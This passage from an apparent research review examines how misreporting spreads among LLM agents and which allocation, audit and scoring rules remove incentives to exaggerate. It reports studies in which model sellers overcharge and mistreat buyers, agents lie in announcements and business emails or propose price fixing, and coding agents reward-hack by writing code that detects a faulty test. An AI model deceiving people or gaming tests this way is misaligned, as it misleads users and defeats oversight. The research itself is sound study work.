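| Sincere overestimate of 1 hour | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The middle case separates imitation from a response to the discount, because an accuracy-seeking agent has no reason to pad when the scheduler takes requests at face value, even if the other agents pad heavily. Habit and error each lead to the same report in every case, so telling them apart requires knowing the agent's private estimate. An agent that pads out of habit believes its job needs 10 hours, while a mistaken agent believes it needs 11.

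The experimenter also has to start with agents that report honestly in the first case. A strategic sender also raises its report when the scheduler starts to discount, but that doesn't show distortion spreading to an honest agent.

### Buyers who turn away honest sellers

Customers who can't judge what their car needs may avoid every mechanic, including the good ones. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a similar market in which GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the sellers knew which. The small treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while the big one cost 6 and fixed either. A working treatment was worth 10 to the buyer, who had to pay even if it failed. A buyer that stayed out of the market got 1.6.

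Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers then chose a seller. With no further rules, a seller could give everyone the small treatment and charge for the big one, so its bill could be a false report. A buyer that expects this has an even chance of getting a treatment that works, so being treated is worth 5 to it on average. It should pay no more than 3.4, because above that price it would do better to stay out.

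Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-shot markets for each of four versions of the sellers. In one version the sellers had no stated aim. In the others they were told to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the two sides' total payoff. Sellers with no stated aim and those told to maximize their own payoff always intended to give the small treatment and charge for the big one. These sellers priced the big treatment at 7 or 8 on average, and no buyer hired them.

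Buyers also refused all trade with the sellers that cared about fairness, although these sellers mostly intended to be honest, apart from giving some unnecessary big treatments. Their prices averaged 4 and 8, so an honest seller would have left a buyer with 4 on average, compared with 1.6 from staying out. But buyers couldn't see which kind of seller they faced. They had good reason to fear cheating, and a cheat charging 8 would have left them with −3.

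But the study didn't measure what buyers expected, and they may have been avoiding high prices. Nearly all buyers hired the sellers that maximized total payoff, which charged 2 and 6. These sellers were honest, but being cheated at a price of 6 would have left a buyer with −1, so a buyer that feared cheating should have avoided them.

A second version required sellers to charge for the treatment they actually gave, so buyers could work out a seller's motive from its prices. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which earned them 3 on either treatment and gave them no financial reason to choose the wrong one, but no buyer hired them. Sellers with no stated aim charged 4 and 7, so they earned more from the small treatment and had a reason to give it to everyone, yet every buyer took part in their market. Many of the self-interested sellers intended to cheat even though it wouldn't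 have earned them more, so the buyers were lucky to avoid them.

Under a third rule, sellers were liable for fixing the problem. All buyers then took part, but sellers without a stated concern for others still overcharged when they could.

### Fraud that survives repeated trade

Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination of aims and rules. They left out liability because every buyer had already entered the one-shot market under that rule. Sellers now cut their prices after finding no customers. When the sellers were self-interested and no rule applied, almost all buyers took part from the fourth round on, but sellers kept cheating.

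The next table shows how often sellers gave the small treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter that used nearly the same rules. Where buyers could identify sellers, each buyer knew only its own history with them.

| Sellers | Neither rule | Buyers can identify sellers | Bill must match treatment | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
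| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The two rules together halved this kind of cheating among people but hardly affected the self-interested models. A sentence in the prompt about the seller's aim made far more difference than either rule.

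Lower prices acted as a discount for expected cheating, but the discount was too small. Buyers should have refused to pay more than 3.4 to a seller that always cheats. Where the bill didn't have to match the treatment, they paid 3.9 to 4.7 on average to sellers that were self-interested or had no stated aim. The buyers that could identify self-interested sellers kept buying even though they had enough experience to expect cheating. They earned 55 in total per market over the 16 rounds, but would have earned 102 by staying out.

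Buyers facing self-interested sellers earned much more, 160, when the sellers were anonymous. Luck may explain much of this surprising difference. These sellers gave almost everyone the small treatment, so a purchase usually worked only if the problem was small. The reported prices and earnings imply that about 69% of purchases worked in the anonymous markets and 48% in the markets where buyers could identify sellers, so buyers in the anonymous markets probably happened to have more small problems.

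When the bill didn't have to match the treatment, sellers that cared about fairness gave unnecessary big treatments about 22 percentage points more often if buyers could identify the seller. Erlei and Meub suggest that these sellers were trying to even out payoffs. The result might look like honest sellers changing their behavior to avoid suspicion, but the small treatment would have fixed the same problems, so the big one gave buyers no extra evidence of honesty.

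Distortion therefore occurred in the markets, and in the one-shot version buyers' caution harmed honest sellers, but there is no evidence that honest sellers started to misreport. Sellers could communicate with buyers only through prices, which limited how they could respond to suspicion.

### Announcements that become more honest

The fourth step is easier to look for when agents repeatedly make statements to the same partners. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the researchers assigned each model's announcement, but in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own. Groups of five played six different games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down its planned move and announcement, then made its announcement, heard the others' and chose its move. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it saw those ratings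 when it planned the next round.

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements were false from the start, because the agents' private plans already described a different move. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another.

In the first of those games, five diners split a restaurant bill. Each earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any single diner gains by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive meal, whatever they had announced. When Llama-4-Maverick agents played among themselves, they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Their announcements were false 98% of the time, yet they earned nearly the full 3, so the number of false statements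 is a poor measure of harm.

False announcements usually became less common or stayed level over the ten rounds, whereas they should have become more common if expecting lies led agents to lie more. In the restaurant game, all the Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The agents behaved alike in the first round, before they had seen one another do anything, so a shared habit can easily look like contagion.

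The only clear rise was in GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements, which went from 10% to between 33% and 38% in a game where one player has to volunteer for a lower payoff or everybody loses. But only 4.5% of these breaks appeared in its earlier plans, so most were changes of mind after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to agents that seemed willing to do it.

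When GPT-5.2 and Claude played the restaurant game together, about 90% of agents began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they ordered the same meal and earned the same payoff of 2 throughout. Experience of lies made their reports more honest, probably because nobody was acting on the announcements, so a false one gained nothing.

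A single Llama agent did much worse among other models. With four GPT-5.2 agents it earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37 each, and with four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which fits that explanation. But Llama also ordered the cheap meal when playing with its own copies, even though they kept announcing the expensive one, so misplaced trust may explain only part of its poor results.

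The experiment may also have encouraged planned lies by requiring each agent to give its intended move and its intended announcement separately. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, made the same comparison between private plans and behavior in a resource-gathering simulation where agents could talk freely. Less than 5% of the deception there was planned, compared with more than 96% for the same models when the rules required announcements. Much of the planned deception in the free conversations involved leaving things out, which a check for false statements would miss.

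*When Agents Lie* comes closer than the market study to observing the whole process, because it records misreporting, trust and later behavior. It can't show which of these caused the others, because the trust ratings changed along with the agents' experience of moves and payoffs. In a related simulation from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of how well their neighbors' declared attacks had matched their actual ones. Agents with this record used up shared resources more slowly, which suggests that knowing about past lies can change what agents do.

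### False claims in a year of business emails

Most of these games give models the exact value of each outcome. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary work. It analyzes 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each lasting a simulated year, in which agents running on 13 models operated competing vending machines at the same location. The instructions told the agents to run a profitable business and didn't mention honesty or deception.

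A language-model judge, together with a program that checked claims against the simulator's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Two judges from other model families classed 11.5% and 10.4% as misaligned.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email to a rival that had recently sent them one. The odds were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the rival's last five emails had been misaligned, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The ratio was 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself at other times, so the pattern doesn't arise just because some agents misbehave more than others.

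Agents could send misaligned replies to misaligned emails without having learned to expect distortion. Two agents arguing about a missing payment may both get the facts wrong in several emails. An agent that agrees to a proposal to fix prices also sends a misaligned reply, but it has accepted the proposal rather than discounted it. A misaligned reply could also be retaliation. The study does not record what agents expected of each other or how much they believed.

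The odds that an email was misaligned also fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year, which counts against a steady escalation. The decline appeared within individual agents too, so the bankruptcy of the worst offenders can't fully explain it.

Simple error is a serious alternative explanation here, because about 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims. The main judge examined the available reasoning behind 131 of these emails and found no explicit intention to mislead, though it saw only summaries of the models' reasoning and may have missed some cases. However, in 69 emails that had passed the first two checks, the reasoning showed an agent knowingly misrepresenting something.

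The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked with a banking tool, and 73% of those claims came within a simulated day of reading the account. An honest agent that misread its account would look the same in these records as a dishonest one that ignored it. Low stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by a factor of 1.58 under the main judge, though the effect was less clear under the other judges. This doesn't establish whether the agents were lying or mistaken, because an agent short of stock has more reason to lie and also more to keep track of.

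### Cheating that agents copy

The strongest evidence that bad behavior passes from one agent to another comes from programming tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it, making the code falsely appear to solve the problem.

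Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

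Vaid then changed what agents saw along with the cheat. These figures are also for gpt-5.6-luna and come from several of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, and an honest teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
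| An unlabeled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, a habit shared by all copies of the model can't explain these differences. Careless error can't explain them either, since code that recognizes one particular test is hard to write by accident. The remaining explanations are imitation and a response to expected distortion.

Imitation fits the results much better, because the automatic check gave honest code the same result however many teammates had cheated, which left the agents no discount to offset. This is the middle case in the cluster test, where an imitator changes its report and an agent that responds only to the discount doesn't. Many agents also copied a cheat that the record showed had failed. They may have been following a working example, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the teammate's code showed how to pass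 it.

Some agents were probably also responding to incentives, since an accepted cheat is evidence that cheating works. Even a bare statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that statement. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the fact that a teammate's cheat had been accepted as a reason to copy it. An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that a reader will believe a false report, which is almost the opposite of learning that the reader will discount a true one.

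One result comes closer to the fourth step. When agents saw that correct code from six honest teammates had failed, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty. The agents who saw the failures had evidence that honest work would be marked down, as a literally truthful report is when a scheduler discounts every report. However, a faulty test had caused the failures, not earlier cheating.

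Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. It rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after a single planted agent cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In a separate experiment, the habit did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. The spread seems to depend mostly on the agent being able to see the cheat itself, whereas an expectation of distortion should survive a change of task as long as the reader stays the same.

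### Amplification without misreporting

Numbers can grow as they pass from agent to agent even if nobody misreports. In the beer game, a management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next firm up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks. Each supplier must infer demand from the orders it receives, and small changes in sales can turn into large swings at the factory.

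In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four roles. The agents all aimed to keep the whole chain's costs low and couldn't send messages. Across repeated runs with the same customer demand, orders still varied more at each step up the chain. One agent's erratic order changed the stock and backlog that the next agent had to respond to.

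Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a similar effect with DeepSeek and GPT models that each minimized their own costs. Customer demand varied randomly within a fixed range that the agents knew, but the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the supply chain. Showing agents the other firms' stock and backlogs reduced this increase.

Delays and poor planning are enough to produce the swings in the factory's order book, even if the distributor never pads its orders. Customers do pad orders when several of them compete for scarce stock, because each can claim a larger share by asking for more. In the beer game each supplier has just one customer, so there is no share to compete for. Evidence that figures grow along a chain of agents therefore doesn't show that any of them misreported. Showing that requires comparing each figure with what its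 sender believed.

### Changing only what agents expect

The most direct way to isolate the effect of expected distortion is to tell some agents that others may be dishonest while keeping everyone honest. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer did this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that had to settle on one number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and didn't care which number won. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if its agents all ended up with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

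In one version, the prompt said that the group might contain malicious agents trying to prevent agreement, and in the other it said that everyone was honest and cooperative. Neither version included any malicious agents. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Groups with the warning also took about twice as long to agree. Unsuccessful groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing.

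Suspicion alone can thus make a group work worse, which supports the idea that agents act differently when they expect distortion. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways. One called the task a "Byzantine Consensus Game" and the other a "Cooperative Consensus Game", so part of the effect may come from the encouragement to cooperate. Qwen3-14B is also a small model, and the smaller Qwen3-8B reached valid agreement in only 15.8% of runs across both versions.

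The experiment can't show whether suspicion makes honest agents misreport, because each number an agent proposed was an offer to the group, not a claim about a fact that only the sender knew. None of these studies varies expected distortion while holding actual distortion fixed and measures how honest agents report what they know. The closest result is the change in unbiased experts' recommendations in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, but those experts were humans who were paid to make a sale.

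## Which rules remove the reason to exaggerate?

Whether one agent's exaggeration gives another a reason to exaggerate depends on how the receiver combines their reports. Suppose three agents on the cluster must decide what percentage of the machines to reserve for short jobs. They want 20, 60 and 90, and each prefers a result closer to its own figure. The scheduler asks all three what they want and averages the answers.

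If all three agents reported truthfully, the result would be 56.7. The agent that wants 60 could get it by reporting 70, so it already has a reason to exaggerate by 10. The other two do best by reporting 0 and 100, the ends of the scale. The agent that wants 60 then gets 53.3 if it tells the truth and has to report 80 to get 60, so its exaggeration doubles to 20 only because the others exaggerated.

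Now suppose the scheduler takes the median, the middle of the three reports. The agent that wants 20 gains nothing by reporting 0, because 60 is still in the middle. It can change the result only by reporting more than 60, which makes the result worse for it. The agent that wants 60 gets it by telling the truth as long as one of the others reports less than 60 and the other reports more, however extreme those reports are. If the others report 70 and 100, the result is 70, and the agent can't lower it by changing its own report. Exaggeration by others can therefore change the result, but it never gives an agent a reason to exaggerate.

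A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategy-proof rules of this kind that treat agents alike and never pick a result when another would suit everyone better. Each takes the median of the agents' reports and some fixed ballots that the designer adds, with fewer fixed ballots than agents. With three agents and two fixed ballots, the median is the lowest report if both ballots are at 0 and the highest if both are at 100. A designer who thinks one kind of error is worse can therefore choose fixed ballots that make it less likely, without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

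The median shows what the agents want, which may not be what the receiver needs to know. If three agents estimate the same job and each wants a grant 2 hours longer than the job needs, their median will be 2 hours too high.

Strategy-proof rules can also have bad equilibria. If all three agents report 0, no single agent can move the median, so none has a reason to change its report even if all of them want more. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median has many such equilibria, and that some are worse for everyone than another available result. Averaging leads agents to report strategically but doesn't have this problem.

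Medians are harder to use when a decision has several parts. Suppose three people propose to split a budget of 100 among three projects as 60–40–0, 60–0–40 and 0–60–40. The project medians are 60, 40 and 40, which add up to 140, so the designer has to scale them down. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, compared a scaled median with the average in a laboratory experiment. Under the average, participants made extreme proposals when the best strategy was easy to spot, as theory predicts. The results for the scaled median were mixed.

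### Dividing a limited supply

Orders for scarce goods raise the same problem. Suppose two buyers each need 60 units, and the supplier has 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both buyers order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90, it gets 60 and the truthful buyer gets 40.

The other buyer would have to order 135 to get 60 units as well, and the first would then have to order 202.5. Each buyer's best order is one and a half times the other's, so orders grow until they reach some maximum. If that is 300, both order 300 and get 50 each, the same as if they had told the truth. But the supplier can no longer tell from the orders how much more it should produce. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described this kind of escalation in supply chains in 1997.

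Cachon and Lariviere showed in 1999 that equal shares remove the incentive to exaggerate. Each of two buyers can have up to half the stock, and whatever one doesn't want goes to the other. If there are 100 units and both want more than half, a buyer that needs 60 gets 50 whether it orders 60 or 90. A buyer that needs only 30 gets 30 and leaves 70 for the other.

Equal shares ignore differences in need. If one buyer needs 60 units and the other 200, each gets 50, although a supplier that knew their needs might want to give the second buyer more. The rule also depends on the supplier knowing who the buyers are. A buyer that needs 60 could open a second account and order 30 through each. The supplier would then divide the stock among three accounts and fill both small orders, leaving 40 for the honest buyer. The result is the same as if the buyer had ordered 90 under proportional shares. On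 a cluster where one user can run many agents, the scheduler would have to apply the limit to users rather than agents.

### Building the exaggeration into the rule

A designer can often remove the need to exaggerate by exaggerating on the agents' behalf. In the averaging example, the scheduler could ask for the agents' true wishes, work out that they would have reported 0, 80 and 100, and average those numbers. The result is 60, the same as when the agents exaggerate for themselves. This procedure is equivalent to taking the median of the agents' true wishes and two fixed ballots at 33.3 and 66.7, so it is one of Moulin's strategy-proof rules.

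By the revelation principle, if a rule leads to some outcome in equilibrium, another rule leads to the same outcome in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully. The principle doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good or that the truthful equilibrium is the only one. It also assumes that the designer will follow the rule after hearing the truth.

That last assumption does not hold in cheap talk. If the scheduler promises to grant every agent 2 hours more than it reports, an agent that needs 10 hours and wants 12 will truthfully report 10. But once the scheduler knows the job needs 10 hours, it would rather grant 10. If agents expect it to break the promise, they will go back to padding their reports.

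Both sides can benefit if the receiver is able to keep such a promise. In Crawford and Sobel's example with a bias of 0.12, a receiver that always added 0.12 to the sender's report would have an expected squared error of 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender would also get exactly the action it wants.

Often nobody can make the promise. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should shape how people design AI agents, for example through payments, but acknowledge that open-source and decentralized systems often have no central authority to impose payments. In such a system, each receiver decides for itself what to do with a report.

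Agents also have to understand the rule. Suppose the middle agent wants 60 and wrongly believes that the scheduler averages the reports. If the others report 0 and 100, it reports 80 to bring the average to 60, but the scheduler uses the median, so it gets 80. Mistakes like this are plausible for language models, since the agents in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* inflated their confidence less when they had help calculating their payoffs.

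### Auditing some of the reports

When no strategy-proof rule is available, a receiver can check a sample of reports and penalize false ones. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an agency that pays benefits according to what applicants claim. The agency announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim.

In their worked example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share $p$ of the claims for 2, a false claim is worth

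$$2-4p$$

on average. An honest claim by the same applicant is worth 1, so lying pays only if $p$ is below one quarter.

When the audit rate is just below one quarter, everyone claims 2 and the agency's payoff is about 0.25 per applicant, but just above one quarter, everyone is honest and the payoff is about 1.88. At exactly one quarter, applicants with the lower entitlement are indifferent and may all lie, so the agency should audit slightly more often than that.

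Most schemes have more than two levels of payment. Das and colleagues show that applicants in these schemes lie only if their honest payment is below a threshold, which is the value of the best available lie and is the same for every liar. Preventing every lie isn't always worthwhile. In simulations with three levels, when most applicants were entitled to the top payment, the agency did better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to stop the others from lying.

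Das and colleagues prove that an agency gains no advantage by watching claims come in before deciding how much to audit, if penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. Doubling the penalty, however, halves the audit rate needed for honesty.

Unlike a discount, an accurate audit leaves honest applicants no worse off, so it gives them no reason to inflate their claims. But the paper assumes that audits never make mistakes and leaves noisy verification as an open problem. Suppose audits wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest claims they check. If the agency audits 30% of claims and the penalty is 4, an honest applicant loses 0.12 on average. Doubling the penalty and halving the audit rate would leave that average unchanged but concentrate the loss on fewer applicants.

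Requests would be hard to audit accurately. A scheduler can detect that a job finished at hour 10 after its agent requested 12 hours, but not whether the agent padded the request or sincerely overestimated. If it penalizes both, honest agents with unpredictable jobs will have a reason to request too little. Agents could also hide padding by keeping a finished job running until hour 12, like the users who ran useless loops to keep their machines looking busy.

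### Penalties when the official language is imperfect

An audit needs a standard to check reports against, and that standard may be misleading. Suppose an agent must state on a request form how many hours a job would take on a standard machine, but the job will run on a different one. The agent knows how long the job will actually take. If the scheduler penalizes any departure from the form's definition, the agent will report the standard-machine figure even when it is a poor guide to the actual time.

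In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the sender faces one penalty for departing from the official figure and another for leaving the receiver with a false belief, so the sender partly corrects for flaws in the official language. Raising the penalty for departing from the official figure reduces exaggeration, but it also discourages these corrections, so more of the language's noise reaches the receiver.

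The table applies their formulas to a sender that knows the true value and gains 1 for each unit it adds to the receiver's estimate. The variance of the true values, the variance of the noise in the language, and the weight on deception are all 1.

| Weight on lying | Average inflation | Receiver's uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.24 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 44% |

Someone who judged the system by how closely reports matched the official figures would choose the heaviest lying penalty, but the receiver learns the least under that penalty. This effect occurs only if the sender also cares about deception. Otherwise, the sender passes on all the noise in the language whatever the lying penalty, and the receiver keeps 50% of its uncertainty in every row.

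A heavier deception penalty instead improves the information but increases inflation. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that when lying and deception are penalized separately, penalizing deception heavily and tolerating some lying achieves nearly full information with the least burden on the sender. Penalizing statements mainly when they are both false and misleading can reduce that burden further. Either approach requires the enforcer to judge what the receiver came to believe, which is harder than comparing a report with a log.

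### Penalties based on complaints

An online marketplace often can't check whether a seller's claims are true, but it can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only those complaints. Language models wrote product listings for competing sellers, using a partial list of each product's true features. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model, even though the prompt told them to be honest.

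Honest sellers also get complaints, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The penalty therefore ignores complaints up to a tolerance $\tau$. If $D$ is the complaint rate and $r$ is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, the seller loses reputation equal to

$$c(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau),$$

where $c$ sets the overall severity and $\lambda$ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so each false claim from such a seller leads to fewer complaints. They set $\tau$ at about 7.5% and $\lambda$ at about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate then loses nothing, and at a rate of 15% a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation.

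In simulated markets with 30 sellers each, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no tolerance.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote, though it protected buyers by reducing sales for poorly rated sellers. The models became more honest only when they also received a short note after their rating fell, with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

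A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect, so the content of the note mattered. Explaining the penalty in the prompt every round worked less well, and about half the added features were still false. This fits Erlei and Meub's finding that reputation did little to restrain self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers in their markets. An incentive that should make honesty the best response may do nothing if the agent doesn't connect its losses with its own false claims. A marketplace can impose a penalty, but it may not be able to add notes to the prompts of agents that other companies run.

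A perfectly rational seller could lie just enough to keep its complaints within the tolerance. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers under their main assumptions and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The rule stops working when complaints about lies are hardly more frequent than mistaken ones. It also estimates the normal complaint rate from the market, and this works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers lie, the marketplace may tolerate complaints about lies as noise.

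Yang and colleagues didn't test collusion. All the mistaken complaints in their simulation came from satisfied buyers, but rivals could file false complaints on purpose. Sellers might also leave out true claims that tend to attract complaints, just as the good mechanic refuses to do necessary engine repairs to protect a reputation.

### Scoring agents against one another

Some reports, such as product ratings, have no objective truth to check against. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) studies systems that pay each agent according to how its report compares with another agent's report on the same thing. If the other agent is truthful, a well-designed payment makes reporting truthfully the best response.

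The simplest version pays 1 when two reports match. Suppose 90% of past buyers called a product good and a new buyer finds it bad. The new buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the next person will also call it bad, up from 10%. Reporting "good" still has a 70% chance of matching, so the buyer expects to earn more by hiding the bad experience.

The Peer Truth Serum corrects this by dividing the payment for a match by the answer's share of past reports. Reporting "bad" is worth $0.3/0.1=3$ on average, while reporting "good" is worth $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. Reporting truthfully is the best response whenever an experience raises the expected frequency of the truthful answer by a larger proportion than that of any other answer.

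Faltings and colleagues assume that agents start with the same beliefs and don't collude. Two agents that agreed to report "bad" whatever they found would earn 10 each, until the published share of "bad" reports rose. Unlike the median, peer scoring can also give honest agents a reason to exaggerate when they expect others to. An agent that expects its peers to pad their estimates by 2 hours has to pad its own by 2 hours to match them.

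Even small disagreements about where to draw the line between two reports can destroy the information they carry. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but may report only "high" or "low". Each impression combines the essay's quality, which is the same for all graders, with the grader's own error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve centered on 0, and graders earn 1 when their reports agree.

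Suppose the teacher asks graders to report "high" for any impression above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should then report "high", but the essay's quality is probably closer to average than that impression suggests. The chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1 is only about 48%, so the grader does better by reporting "low". Once graders near the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and graders just above it now have the same reason to report "low". Eventually everyone reports "low" about every essay. If the threshold starts below 0, it falls until everyone reports "high". A threshold of exactly 0 stays there only if nothing disturbs it.

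A scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh rewards graders for matching on the same essay, minus a penalty for how often their reports match on different essays. Graders who always report "low" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Graders who match 70% of the time on the same essay and 50% on different ones earn 0.2. Frongillo and colleagues show that this penalty can make blind agreement unstable. However, often only one informative dividing line between "low" and "high" is an equilibrium, and it depends on the graders' information rather than the teacher's instructions. Asking for "low", "medium" or "high" and then converting the answers into two grades gives the teacher more choice over where the line falls.

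### Whom the receiver listens to

*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a platform that combines reports from several networks into a weighted average. Each agent wants the result to be close to its own opinion but loses something by misreporting, and the loss can differ between networks. In equilibrium, every agent that disagrees with the final result reports a more extreme opinion than it holds. A platform that takes the reports at face value will therefore overestimate how divided the agents are.

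These exaggerations may cancel out. If the earlier agents that want 20, 60 and 90 have equal influence on a single channel, with no limits on reports and a misreporting cost of 2 each, they report about 14, 61 and 96 in this model. The average is still 56.7, the same as the average of what they want. If the agent that wants 90 has a misreporting cost of only 1, the result rises to 58.2. The result is distorted only if the agents with lower misreporting costs also hold unusual opinions.

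An agent's power to manipulate the result is the sum, across channels, of its squared influence divided by its misreporting cost. An agent with an influence of 0.2 on one channel and a cost of 1 scores 0.04. If the platform splits that influence equally between two such channels, the score halves to 0.02. If the second channel is anonymous and the cost there is only 0.1, the score rises to 0.11. Giving the anonymous channel only a tenth of the agent's influence would bring the score to about 0.036, slightly below the original 0.04. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that linking an agent's identity across channels removes the extra distortion caused by differences in cost. The platform in their model always averages, so they leave open how much a median would help.

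Reports also depend on who else receives them. In *Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), each agent holds one piece of the information that everyone needs. It wants its action to suit the total, adjusted for its own bias, and to be close to its neighbors' actions. The paper's formula implies that this desire to coordinate lets two agents whose biases differ by 0.12 use three cells, compared with two in Crawford and Sobel's example.

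Two agents with the same bias who talk only to each other can divide the scale as finely as they like. If a third agent whose bias differs by 0.5 hears the same messages, the formula allows each of the first two only two cells. Each would like to influence the third agent, so even its like-minded partner can't trust a finer report. Bhowmik and colleagues also find that agents with identical preferences may communicate only roughly when all messages go through one central agent, although they could share almost everything if they all heard one another.

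### Users who misreport to their own agents

An agent that reports faithfully will still send a false figure if its user gave it one. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study software agents that play a game repeatedly and learn to do well against one another. What a user tells its agent also affects what the other agents learn to do, so the user may gain by misreporting even though its own agent tries to serve it.

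In one example, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs a firm one half to make. Each firm tells its agent its cost, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| Costs the firms report to their agents | First firm's output and profit | Second firm's output and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2, the truth | 1/6 and 1/36 | 1/6 and 1/36 |
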